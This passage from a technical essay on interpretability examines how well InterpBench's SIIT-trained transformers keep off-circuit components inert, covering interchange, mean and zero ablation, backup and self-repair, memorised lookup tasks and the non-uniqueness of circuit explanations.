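| Adam's beta 1 and beta 2 | 0.9 and 0.999 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Learning rate | Fixed | Falls from 0.001 to 0.0002 |
| Pairs per batch | 512 | 256 |
| Off-circuit components swapped | One | Each with probability 1/2 |
| IIT weight | 1 | 1 |
| Behaviour weight | 1 | 0.4 |
| Strictness weight | 0.4 to 10 | 0.4 to 1 |
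| Score at which training can stop | 100% | 99.9% |

Anders and Garriga-Alonso set the behaviour weight and the strictness weight to 0.4 each, so that together they would be less than the IIT weight of 1, because matching the high-level model is the hardest part of the training. Arcuschin didn't always keep to this. The models in his earlier upload have a strictness weight of 0.4, but in the later one four have 0.7, with a different random seed, and six have 1. He seems to have retried some tasks with new settings after the first ones failed, which would fit the earlier experiments, where the results depended a lot on task and seed.

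### Which components did the later training constrain?

Three of the released settings relate to how strictly the later models follow their circuits. The first, "siit_sampling: sample_all", presumably refers to the random subsets described above. Gupta and colleagues describe sampling with a probability of one half for these models, so the name probably doesn't mean that every off-circuit component is swapped at every update.

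The second is the 99.9% threshold for stopping early. Another setting, "val_iia_sampling: all", suggests that IIA is now an average over all aligned components, as Anders and Garriga-Alonso proposed. An average can hide one weak component. If four of a circuit's five aligned components score 100%, the fifth can score as low as 99.5% and the average will still reach 99.9%. Not all the later models reach the threshold in their published scores. The model that counts how often each token occurs has an SIIA of 99.623%. Its training may have reached the epoch limit first, or the final test may have used different pairs.

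The third entry, "include_mlp: false", could matter more. The main models have it set to true. The later training can hardly have ignored MLPs altogether, because in a task such as adding 1 to each number the whole algorithm belongs in an MLP. More likely, the strictness loss selected only from the attention heads. If so, training never penalised off-circuit MLPs in these models for influencing the output, and a high SIIA may apply only to the heads.

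In the later fraction model, which handles sequences of up to 60 tokens, the circuit uses the MLP in the first layer and a head in the second, so the second MLP is off-circuit. That MLP comes after the averaging head and can read its output, so it could do part of the calculation without raising the IIT loss, like the later node that doubled a value and added 2 in the earlier example. The settings don't show that this happened. The weights are public, so anyone could check with interchange interventions on the off-circuit MLPs.

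## Does any single off-circuit component still affect the output?

For the 16 main models and the IOI model, Gupta and colleagues intervened on each component in turn and recorded how often the answer changed. They did the same for networks trained with IIT alone and for the compiled Tracr networks.

### Measuring an effect

Their main measure is the node effect. For a base input b, a source input s and a component C, it is:

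> effect = 1 if N(b, C ← s) ≠ y(b), and 0 otherwise

The notation is the same as in the strictness loss. Averaging over a test dataset gives the share of swaps that change the answer. For numerical tasks, the tolerance is again 0.05.

The formula compares the new output with the correct answer, but the captions in *INTERPBENCH* describe a comparison with the network's original output. The two comparisons are the same for a classifier that is always right, but they can differ for numerical answers. For example, if the correct answer is 0.50 and a swap moves the network's output from 0.47 to 0.44, the output has moved by 0.03 but is now 0.06 from the correct answer.

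Node effect also misses changes in the network's confidence that leave the top answer in place. For classification tasks, Gupta and colleagues therefore report a second measure based on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

> normalised KL = (K(swap) − K(base)) / (K(source) − K(base))

Each K is the divergence between one of the network's outputs and the correct answer for the base. K(swap) uses the output after the swap, while K(base) and K(source) use the ordinary outputs on the base and the source. A score of 0 means the swap did nothing, and 1 means the swap made the output as wrong for the base as the network's ordinary output on the source.

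When there is one correct class, K is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives it. If that probability is 0.98 on the base, 0.90 after a swap and 0.02 on the source, the values of K are about 0.02, 0.11 and 3.91. The normalised KL is then (0.11 − 0.02) / (3.91 − 0.02), or about 0.02. The node effect is 0 because the correct class still has the highest probability. The normalised KL is unreliable when the base and the source have the same answer, because the denominator is then close to zero.

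### Networks trained with IIT alone

The IIT networks had the same training setup as the SIIT networks, except that the strictness weight was 0. On seven randomly chosen tasks, off-circuit components consistently had high node effects in the IIT networks and low ones in the SIIT networks, much like the idle parts of the Tracr networks. The normalised KL results were similar on five classification tasks. This is useful evidence for SIIT because the criterion for stopping training was based on whether answers were correct and did not require the probabilities to stay the same.

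A plot covering all 16 tasks compares each component's effect in the IIT network with its effect in the SIIT network. The paper and Gupta's online account differ on which axis shows which method, so the labels are worth checking. Several off-circuit components have much higher effects under IIT, and Gupta concludes that the SIIT model "genuinely doesn't use them". The interchange results mostly support this conclusion, but the zero-ablation results complicate it.

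### Results for each task

The table gives the largest effect of any off-circuit component under each kind of replacement, with the benchmark's case numbers in brackets.

| Task | Interchange | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far (3) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Fraction of opening minus closing brackets (4) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Copy the input (8) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
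| Count words by length (11) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Label tokens as rare, common or frequent (18) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Remove consecutive duplicates (19) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Detect spam keywords (20) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Extract unique tokens (21) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Repeat tokens in a cascade (26) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| The other seven main tasks | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| IOI | 0.001 | 0.00 | Not reported |

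In 12 of the 16 main models, the effect of every off-circuit component under interchange interventions rounds to 0.00. In every model except the one that copies its input, all aligned components have larger effects than any off-circuit component. For example, the model that extracts unique tokens has the second-largest off-circuit effect, 0.04, but its weakest aligned component has an effect of 0.13. In the copying model, one aligned component has no effect. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the effects of components inside and outside the published IOI circuit overlapped.

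The largest off-circuit effect is in the fraction model, where one component changes the answer in 9% of swaps. The upper quartile is 2%, so at least one other component has some effect too. This was also the task that needed a strictness weight of 10. These effects are small compared with those of the aligned components, which change the answer every time, but a discovery method that correctly detected them would be scored as wrong against the edge labels.

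A node effect of 0.09 is hard to reconcile with the rule that training continued until SIIA reached 100%. The validation set may have lacked the pairs that show the effect, or validation may have tested too few components, as Anders and Garriga-Alonso found it did for IIA. The scoring could also explain part of the discrepancy. If SIIA compares the new output with the original output and node effect compares it with the correct answer, a small change in the output can pass the first test and fail the second.

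For the 69 later models, Gupta and colleagues give an overall SIIA for each task but no effects for individual components. Nearly all the scores are above 99.9%. If a score of 99.9% is an average over single swaps of ten off-circuit components, one of them could still change the answer in 1% of its swaps.

### What mean ablation adds

Mean ablation gives the same off-circuit maxima as interchange interventions in all 16 main tasks, to two decimal places. Gupta and colleagues describe mean ablation as a robustness check, because training used only interchange interventions.

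It isn't a very independent check, because mean ablation can't detect a constant component either. It adds something only when a component varies.

Mean ablation was also less sensitive here. The aligned components of the spam model have an effect of 1.00 under interchange interventions but only 0.22 under mean ablation. For a model that classifies emojis, the effect drops from 1.00 to 0.31. An off-circuit component that carried information could therefore look weaker under mean ablation.

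### Why zero ablation disagrees

With zero ablation, off-circuit components have measurable effects in eight of the 16 tasks. The bracket model is the most extreme, with half of its off-circuit components having an effect of 0.75 or more and a quarter having an effect of 0.96 or more. Its aligned components range from 0.82 to 0.98, so zero ablation doesn't separate the two groups. The same off-circuit components have effects of 0.00 under the other two replacements.

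The strictness loss allows this, since an off-circuit component may supply a constant that the rest of the network needs.

Suppose the high-level model is again 3x + 2, but the aligned node computes only 3x, an off-circuit node always writes 2, and the network adds the two. The dataset contains the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4. The base is 1 and the source is 4.

| Run on the base input | Aligned node | Off-circuit node | Output | Target |
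|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Interchange on the aligned node | 12 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Interchange on the off-circuit node | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean ablation of the off-circuit node | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero ablation of the off-circuit node | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The IIT, strictness and behaviour losses are all zero, even though the "+2" comes from a node outside the circuit and zero-ablating that node removes it. Unlike the cancelling nodes in the earlier example, this node incurs no training penalty.

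In the example, zero ablation would make the answer wrong on every input, so the node effect would be 1. Many of the measured effects are below 1, and a constant output can also explain those. In a classification task, suppose an off-circuit component always adds 0.5 to the score of class A. If A leads B by 3.0 to 2.0, removing the component leaves A ahead at 2.5. If A leads by 3.0 to 2.6, B wins after the removal. Removing the component would change the answer only when the scores are close, so its effect could easily be 0.11.

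For numerical answers, an intermediate effect may mean that later components react to the missing constant differently on different inputs. The constant could also differ between token positions. An interchange intervention replaces the value at each position with the source's value at the same position, so a component that always writes 1 at the first token and 3 at the second would pass.

### Does a constant contribution count against the circuit?

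Gupta and colleagues write that the result "may indicate that INTERPBENCH circuits are not entirely true", but that it also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

One good argument for the second reading is that where a network stores a constant is partly arbitrary. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that sum to one, so subtracting a fixed vector from all of them subtracts a fixed amount from the head's output. Adding that amount to the layer's bias, a constant that the layer writes on every input, leaves the residual stream unchanged. In the 3x + 2 example, the equivalent change is to move the 2 from the off-circuit node into a bias. The network computes the same function, but the node now writes 0, so zero ablation has no effect. It would be odd if a change that leaves the computation the same could make a circuit correct.

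Optimal ablation avoids this dependence on where the constant is stored. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines it as replacing a component's output with the constant that minimizes the ablated network's expected loss. For the off-circuit node above, that constant is 2, and the loss stays at zero. Ablating the aligned node would still raise the loss, since no single constant can replace 3x.

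The first reading is also partly right. The specification assigns all of 3x + 2 to the aligned node, but that node computes only 3x. Someone who copied the circuit into an empty network would get 3 instead of 5 on the base input. A comment on *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* argues that the right ablation depends on the question, and that zero ablation suits the question of how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. By that standard, the circuit in the example is incomplete. But most circuit discovery is meant to find which components carry information about the input, and for that purpose the constant can be ignored.

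### Are the contributions really constant?

Constants could explain the zero-ablation results. To find out whether they do, Gupta and colleagues looked at the norm (vector length) of each component's output. They report that most off-circuit components with a high zero-ablation effect have very low norms and vary very little.

Their example, a head in the final layer of the fraction model, is less convincing than the general statement. The head has a zero-ablation effect of 0.42 and a norm of 1.51 ± 0.55. If 0.55 is a standard deviation, it is more than a third of the average, which is too large to call the variance very low. Some of the spread could come from differences between token positions, which would be harmless. The norm is inconclusive either way, because a vector can change direction while keeping its length, and its length can change without affecting the answer.

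They also tested whether each component's output correlates with the network's answer. They used the logit lens, which converts one component's output directly into scores for the possible answers. The accompanying *Pearson Correlation Plots* also uses a tuned lens, which is first trained, here on 2,000 examples, to translate the component's output. Many components' outputs were correlated with the answer.

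A component that is correlated with the answer can't be strictly constant, but correlation doesn't measure how much it varies. For example, a component that writes 2 + 0.001x is perfectly correlated with 3x + 2, although its variation on inputs from 1 to 4 would never move the output by as much as 0.05. We would want to know how much each component's contribution to the answer varies across inputs at a fixed position. The interchange results give a rough upper limit on this, since any variation that regularly changed the answer would appear in them.

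Gupta and colleagues say that the role of one component, the final-layer MLP in the model that counts words by length, is "not very well understood", and they leave it for future work. Its zero-ablation effect is 0.11, and its normalised activation norm is 1.33 ± 0.55. The head in the fraction model has the same spread, so the norms don't explain why that head is harmless while the MLP's role is unclear. The MLP's effect under interchange interventions rounds to zero, so the simplest explanation is that it adds a constant that tips close decisions, as in the example with classes A and B, though no published test of this MLP confirms that.

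In the spam model, zeroing any of the aligned components changes no answers, although swapping them changes every answer. A constant contribution doesn't explain this. If these figures are right, information about the input must still reach the output when an aligned component is zeroed. It could come from another aligned component, from an off-circuit one, or directly from the token's original vector through the residual stream. During ordinary swaps, the aligned component's real values would override this other route. The component may never normally take the value zero, so SIIT would not have penalized the route during training.

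### What "inert" means in these models

An off-circuit component counts as inert here if replacing its output with its output on another input from the training distribution leaves the answer unchanged. The answer is unchanged if a numerical output moves by less than 0.05 or the top-ranked class stays the same. By this definition, almost all off-circuit components in the main models are inert. The clearest exceptions are in the fraction model and the model that extracts unique tokens.

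The definition applies to one component at a time, but accuracy falls in most of the main models when all off-circuit components are ablated together. Discovery methods graded on these models should use interchange interventions or mean ablation. With zero ablation, a method may correctly find that the bracket model depends on an off-circuit component, and that finding would be scored as an error.

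## Can off-circuit components back each other up?

The node effects reported so far come from replacing one component at a time. These tests can miss a component's effect if another component does the same job, so off-circuit components might still matter in combination.

### Self-repair in language models

In ordinary language models, this problem is known as self-repair. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small were an early example. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect between whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated, and only a few later layers responded. They were surprised to find this in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

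In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual heads in Pythia-1B, using interchange interventions on a million tokens of text. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, so ablating a head still caused a small, noticeable change in the output. Even heads in the last layer showed some self-repair, although no head or MLP comes after them. The final normalisation can still compensate for their removal, because it rescales the residual stream and can enlarge the remaining contributions when one disappears. Arcuschin's released metadata list a normalisation type for an IOI model but none for the Tracr-based models beside it, so those models probably lack this source of self-repair.

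Two papers from 2026 explain self-repair differently. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes backups as dormant until the main components are removed. Removing three name movers from GPT-2 small reduced the gap between the two names' scores by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

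They also prove that, in the intact network, a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component, with the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when ablated alone. Their method therefore measures each head's effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranks the heads by the increase. This ranking identified the backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ablating heads one at a time. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed.

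Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They asked models whether statements were true or false, and changed the main signal for the answer in steps. The signal's strength, λ, is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway between a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 when the signal has the counterpart's value. They found that a later part of the network contributes to the answer roughly along a straight line:

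> E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is the slope. If γ is negative, the later part opposes the signal even in the intact model. Weakening the signal weakens that opposition, which looks like repair. Of the 81 neurons and similar units tested in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads fitted the line, all with negative slopes.

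Both accounts allow a component to have no measurable effect until another component changes. In the intact model, for example, the contribution is own + γ, which is zero if own is 2 and γ is −2. It rises to 2 when λ is 0 and to 4 when λ is −1.

All these experiments concern parts of a network that compensate for a component doing the task. IIT already penalises this kind of backup, because restoring the original answer after an aligned swap would raise the loss. The strictness loss instead rewards keeping the original answer. A network could satisfy it by ignoring the swapped component or by having enough other copies of the right information. In this respect, the original strictness loss resembles dropout.

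### A majority of spare copies

Anders and Garriga-Alonso suspected that SIIT could produce such copies. They imagined a network with one aligned head, two spare heads and an MLP. If training swaps only one spare head at a time, the MLP could compare the heads' outputs with the input and discard the output that doesn't fit it.

A simpler example uses three off-circuit nodes. The input is 0 or 1, and the high-level model copies it to the output. In the network, the aligned node and all three off-circuit nodes hold a copy of the input. The output follows the aligned node if the off-circuit nodes all agree, and follows their majority otherwise. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 0.

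| Run on the base input | Aligned node | Off-circuit nodes | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap the aligned node | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap one off-circuit node | 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap two off-circuit nodes | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Swap all three | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The IIT loss is zero, and the strictness loss is also zero if training swaps one off-circuit node at a time. Swapping all three together also passes, as the earlier guarantee implies, but swapping any two fails.

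Gong and colleagues use a formula that shows why testing all three nodes together reveals no effect. It splits the effect of a joint intervention into interactions, where the interaction for a set is the part of the effect that its smaller subsets don't account for. If a change from 1 to 0 counts as an effect of 1, each single node has an effect of 0 and each pair has an interaction of 1. The three pairwise interactions sum to 3, but swapping all three nodes has no effect, so the three-way interaction must be −3, which cancels them.

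This wouldn't work with only two off-circuit nodes. Swapping both is the only combination that training doesn't try, and the guarantee covers it because the two nodes are everything apart from the aligned node. But in a transformer, the residual stream also carries the token's original vector past every component. The strictness loss never swaps that vector, so it can serve as the third copy. Two spare heads would then be enough, as Anders and Garriga-Alonso imagined, and the network would fail if both were swapped.

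### How often random subsets would reveal it

Because off-circuit components might back each other up, the revised recipe swaps each one with probability one half. With three such components, a random draw selects exactly two of them 3 times in 8, since three of the eight equally likely subsets have two members.

If the base and source are also random, they differ half the time, so the fault shows up in 3 of 16 examples. The network would have an SIIA of 81.25% on random subsets but 100% on single nodes. A majority vote over more copies is easier to catch. With an odd number n of copies, the output follows the wrong input whenever more than half, but not all, of them are swapped. A random subset does this with probability 1/2 − 1/2ⁿ, or about 49% for seven copies.

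Other faults could be much rarer. If a fault appears only when a particular set of m components is swapped, regardless of the rest, a random draw triggers it with probability 1/2ᵐ. If the fault also requires all the other off-circuit components to keep their base values, the probability is 1/2ⁿ, where n is the number of off-circuit components.

| Off-circuit components | Pairs | Non-empty subsets |
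|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 8 | 28 | 255 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,575 |
| 118 | 6,903 | About 3.3 × 10³⁵ |

The network that computes fractions of "x" has only eight off-circuit components, so testing every subset of them is easy. With 10,000 pairs of inputs per subset, it would take 2.55 million runs of a very small network. Testing every subset is impossible for GPT-2 small, which has 118 heads outside its published IOI circuit.

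### Ablating all off-circuit components together

The 16 main models are the most likely to contain backups, because their training swapped off-circuit components one at a time. Gupta and colleagues tested them by ablating all off-circuit components at once. The table compares the resulting accuracy with the largest effect of mean-ablating any single off-circuit component.

| Task | Largest single effect | Accuracy, all mean-ablated | Accuracy, all zero-ablated |
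|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far (3) | 0.09 | 0.0 | 0.131 |
| Fraction of opening minus closing brackets (4) | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.248 |
| Copy the input (8) | 0.01 | 0.632 | 0.634 |
| Repeat tokens in a cascade (26) | 0.00 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Abbreviate each token (29) | 0.00 | 0.741 | 0.891 |
| Detect spam keywords (20) | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.995 |
| Classify emojis (36) | 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| The other nine main tasks | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.805 to 0.967 | 0.527 to 0.989 |

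Only the spam and emoji models keep perfect accuracy under mean ablation. In those two, the aligned components can do the task with constants everywhere else. This doesn't rule out a majority like the one above, which would also pass because all three copies would agree when set to their average value, and the output would follow the aligned node.

The single effects are almost no help in predicting the other results. The bracket model gets 47.5% of its answers wrong in the joint test, although every single effect rounds to 0.00 and so can't be much above 0.005. If the joint failures were the sum of the single failures, the model would need about 95 off-circuit components, which would take 19 layers at no more than five components per layer.

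Gupta and colleagues point out that the tolerance for numerical answers is stricter than the test for classifiers. This may explain why the fraction and bracket models do worst. But the copying and cascade models are classifiers, and each loses more than a third of its accuracy.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how the fraction model's accuracy changes with the tolerance. Accuracy is close to zero for tolerances below 0.1, then 28.9% at 0.1, 84.1% at 0.25 and 98.9% at 0.5. Most of the errors are not near misses, since about 71% of outputs move by more than 0.1, which is more than the difference between 1/4 and 1/3. With a tolerance of 0.25, an output of 1/2 would count as correct when the right answer is 1/3, and a tolerance of 0.5 is half the range of possible answers.

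### Three possible explanations

Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating many components at once puts the network's activations off distribution, in a state that ordinary inputs don't produce. This can happen even if the normal values of the off-circuit components don't influence the answer. For example, suppose two off-circuit nodes each write 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, and a later component works as long as at least one of them isn't zero. Mean ablation sets a node to 0, so ablating one node does no harm, but ablating both breaks the network. Interchange interventions never break it, because they can only put in 1 or −1.

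If this were the whole explanation, we would expect mean ablation to do less damage than zero ablation, because a component's mean output is the constant closest to its usual outputs in squared distance. Mean ablation does less damage in ten of the 16 models, but it does more in four, including the fraction and abbreviation models. These four are only weak evidence against the explanation, because a small change to an output in one direction can do more damage than a large change in another.

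Another possibility is that small errors add up. If each of the eight off-circuit components in the fraction model shifted the output by 0.03, each would pass the 0.05 tolerance alone, but together they could shift it by 0.24. The errors in the tolerance test are about that size. In a classifier, small changes in the scores could likewise add up and change the predicted class.

However, the fraction model's accuracy of 0.0 is hard to explain by simple addition. Mean ablation preserves each component's average output, so if the network just added up the resulting shifts, they would average to zero over the dataset, and at least some outputs would probably stay near their original values. Almost every output moved by more than 0.05, so something further along probably responds nonlinearly. It can't be the off-circuit MLP in the second layer, because that is ablated too. A shift that depends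 on token position could also explain the result if the averages were taken over all positions.

The third explanation is that the network really depends on the off-circuit components jointly, because they back each other up. In the copying and cascade models, mean and zero ablation give almost the same accuracy. We would expect this if the components jointly carried information, because replacing their outputs with either constant would remove it. But we would also expect it if their average outputs were close to zero, since the two ablations would then be nearly identical. The published results don't settle which explanation is right, and the answer may differ between models.

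Joint interchange interventions would help to separate these explanations. They give all off-circuit components values from the same source input, so the values occur together on a real input. If accuracy recovers, mean ablation probably lowered it by creating an unusual state. If accuracy stays low, the next step is to compare the output shift from the joint intervention with the sum of the shifts from intervening on each component alone. The two would be roughly equal if small errors add up, whereas backup would produce a large joint shift and single shifts near zero.

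Smaller subsets would also need testing, since the majority example passes when all three copies are swapped. Gupta and colleagues report no joint interchange test of the 16 main models, and nobody else appears to have published one. The IIT guarantee can't replace such a test, because it applies only when the token's original vector is swapped too.

### The models trained on random subsets

Gupta and colleagues trained the 69 later models by swapping random subsets, and report SIIA scores between 99.623% and 100% for them. They don't specify whether validation also used random subsets, and how much we can learn about backup from these scores depends on that. The settings from Arcuschin have a separate validation entry for IIA but not for SIIA, so validation may have used the same subsets as training.

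If validation swapped random subsets of the off-circuit components, the scores are good evidence against backup. The majority example would score 81.25%, far below the score of any of these models. Many of the later networks have two layers with four heads each, and when the task treats each token separately, all eight heads can be off-circuit. Even a fault that appeared in only one of the 256 subsets of those heads would lower SIIA by 0.39 percentage points if it changed the answer every time, enough to miss the 99.9% threshold for stopping. But if validation swapped one component at a time, the majority example would score 100%, and the training itself would be the only protection against backup.

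If training swapped only heads, as the "include_mlp: false" setting suggests, it left another gap. A head, an off-circuit MLP and the token's original vector could then form the same kind of majority. Swapping the head would leave the other two copies matching, and training would never swap the MLP along with it.

It should be possible to compare the two recipes directly, because the later models include a second version of the task of removing consecutive duplicates. The later version has an SIIA of 100%. In the original, mean-ablating all off-circuit components lowers accuracy to 0.829, and zero-ablating them lowers it to 0.527. Gupta and colleagues don't report the same joint ablation test for the later version.

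## Do the aligned components compute what they were assigned?

The joint ablations test the off-circuit components. For the aligned components, the main evidence is the IIA score, which compares only outputs. A score of 100% therefore shows that a component's value has the right effect on the answer, but not how the component computes that value or what else its output contains.

### A rule and a list with the same score

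One of the later benchmark tasks is to check whether each number is divisible by 3. Suppose the vocabulary is the numbers 1 to 9, and the planted variable is 1 for multiples of 3 and 0 for other numbers. The aligned MLP could compute the remainder in one network and have memorised the list 3, 6, 9 in another.

| Input | Planted variable | MLP with the rule | MLP with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
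| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 (not in the vocabulary) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two MLPs write the same values on all nine possible inputs, so every swap has the same result in both networks, and both have an IIA of 100%. The MLPs would differ only on an input such as 12, which neither network has a token for.

One aligned component can also do the work assigned to another. Suppose the planted algorithm assigns component A to compute the remainder and component B to check whether it is 0, but in the trained network A only copies the number and B does the whole test. If the base is 4 and the source is 9, swapping A gives B the number 9, and the network answers "yes", as the algorithm does. Swapping B also gives "yes". IIA is 100% even though A never computes a remainder, and the strictness loss is zero because no off-circuit component takes part.

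This network even satisfies the definition of constructive abstraction. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines it using a map for each group of low-level variables, from the group's values to values of its high-level variable. The map must be able to produce every high-level value, but it can be arbitrarily complicated. It can translate A's "4" into "remainder 1", although the map then does the division that A was supposed to do.

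An attention head can likewise carry information either through which positions it attends to or through what it copies from them. Gupta and colleagues trained each head as a unit, and they note that a head may solve its part of the task in either way or with a mixture of both.

### Swaps that rarely change the answer

An IIA score also needs a baseline. In the model that extracts unique tokens, swapping the weakest aligned component changes the answer in 13% of cases. A component that never responded to its input would therefore agree with the algorithm in the other 87%, so an IIA of 90% for that component would be poor.

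The copying model is the extreme case, because interchange interventions on one of its aligned components have no effect on the answer. That component passes every IIA test without having to compute anything. Zero-ablating it still changes about 35% of the answers, so it presumably supplies a constant.

Anders faced this problem when he planted a circuit that checks whether brackets balance. The circuit keeps a running count of opening minus closing brackets and tests that the count never falls below zero and that it ends at zero. Random strings almost never balance, so a transformer can reach about 99% accuracy by always answering "no". Swaps on random strings are also uninformative, because most of the strings fail both tests, and replacing the result of one test with a pass leaves the other failing. Anders therefore made a quarter of the training strings fail only the first test and another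 quarter fail only the second.

### How many tasks are lookups?

After reviewing the 17 models that were public in 2024, Anders concluded that some of the tasks "do not work as intended" and that some are "pure memorization". He doesn't list the faulty ones, but he names five as the most robust: the fraction of "x" (case 3), the bracket fractions (4), labelling tokens by frequency (18), removing consecutive duplicates (19) and extracting unique tokens (21). In all five, the correct output at a position depends on other tokens in the sequence.

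Going by the one-line descriptions in *INTERPBENCH*, however, the right output depends only on the token at the same position in 49 of the 85 Tracr-based tasks (seven of the 16 main ones and 42 of the 69 later ones). I left out tasks that also use the token's position and a few with ambiguous descriptions, such as spam detection. The 49 include taking a square root or a cosine, checking whether a number is prime, and classifying an emoji as positive or negative. With a small vocabulary, a network can solve any of these tasks by storing one answer per token, and no swap could show whether it did that or computed a rule.

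In eight of the main models, the quartiles for the aligned components under mean ablation are all identical, as they would be if the circuit had only one component. In that case, there is no intermediate step to check, and the IIA test only checks whether swapping that component produces the source's answer.

How much this matters depends on what the models are used for. A model with a memorised table in the right MLP can still test whether a method locates the circuit, but it is of little use for testing a method that claims to explain what the MLP does, since "it stores a table" may be the best explanation. Memorisation also affects how we read the results on off-circuit components, because some of the benchmark's cleanest results come from tasks with little to compute. The fraction and unique-token models, which are on Anders's list, had the two largest off-circuit effects under interchange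 interventions.

The later fraction model is better evidence of a general computation. A sequence of 60 tokens has 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible patterns of "x" and other tokens, so the network can't have memorised them. It scores 100% for both accuracy and IIA, with a tolerance of 0.05.

### Several circuits in one MLP

The benchmark models are also unusual because each has only one task. In ordinary networks, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped to produce such polysemantic neurons by planting several circuits that pass through the same MLP.

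They wrote four small algorithms by hand. One checks whether brackets balance, one checks whether there are more opening than closing brackets, one removes consecutive duplicates, and one removes every token that has appeared before. They first trained each into its own transformer, to make sure that heads and MLPs could carry out the steps. Then they merged tasks as follows:

1. A token at the start of each sequence identifies the task, and padding brings all sequences to the same length.
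2. The combined high-level model runs every algorithm on every input and uses the task token to choose which answer to give.
3. Each attention head belongs to at most one task's circuit, but the circuits can share MLPs. An otherwise unused head has the job of reading the task token.
4. SIIT trains one transformer to match the combined model.

Swapping the task head can require the network to apply a bracket algorithm to a sequence of letters. The two vocabularies use the same token numbers, except that "c" has no bracket counterpart, so the high-level model replaces each "c" with a random bracket. The network presumably gets no information about which bracket was used, in which case some of the labels are partly random and no network could match them all.

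The target was 100% for accuracy, IIA and SIIA. Anders measured the released models' accuracy on the same validation set he used during training, with 2,000 samples per circuit, so those scores are not an independent test. More importantly, he ran out of time before checking whether any neuron in the shared MLPs served more than one task.

High scores would not settle that question. A swap replaces the whole MLP, so the network would score just as well if half the neurons handled one task and half handled the other. The training may even encourage such a split. The high-level model runs every algorithm on every input, so a swap between sequences from different tasks requires the shared MLP to have computed both tasks' variables. Features are easiest to pack into a few neurons when they rarely occur together, but here the two tasks' features always occur together.

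Anders wanted to use these models to test sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a component's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a clear meaning. But he saw that if an autoencoder trained on one of these models doesn't find the planted variables, the autoencoder may have failed, or SIIT may not have put those variables there.

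The example with components A and B shows how the second could happen. An autoencoder trained on A would correctly find features for the numbers 1 to 9 and none for the remainder.

Comparing a component's outputs on inputs that give its variable the same value would check this without an autoencoder. The numbers 4 and 7 both leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, so a component that writes only the remainder gives the same output for both, while a component that copies the number does not. If the outputs match and the autoencoder still finds no feature for the remainder, the autoencoder has probably missed it. Gupta and colleagues report no such comparison, and they did not test sparse autoencoders because their models are small and have few features to find.

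### Can several explanations be correct?

Anders assumes that testing will eventually leave one high-level model that truly describes the network. For example, a network that adds three numbers might add two and then the third, or add all three at once, and he expects interventions to show which. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the usual tests single out one explanation, using networks small enough to try every possibility.

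Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 subgraphs that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each subgraph, they listed every way to label its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations, an average of 535.8 labellings per subgraph. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

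This evidence comes from enumeration rather than proof, but the pattern held across many networks. As hidden layer width grew from two to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

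Some of these explanations conflict less than the totals suggest. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 labellings of a single circuit, two of which differ only at the output neuron. If P and Q are the neurons that feed the output, one labelling makes the output "not P" and the other makes it "Q and not P".

| Values from | P | Q | "Not P" | "Q and not P" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
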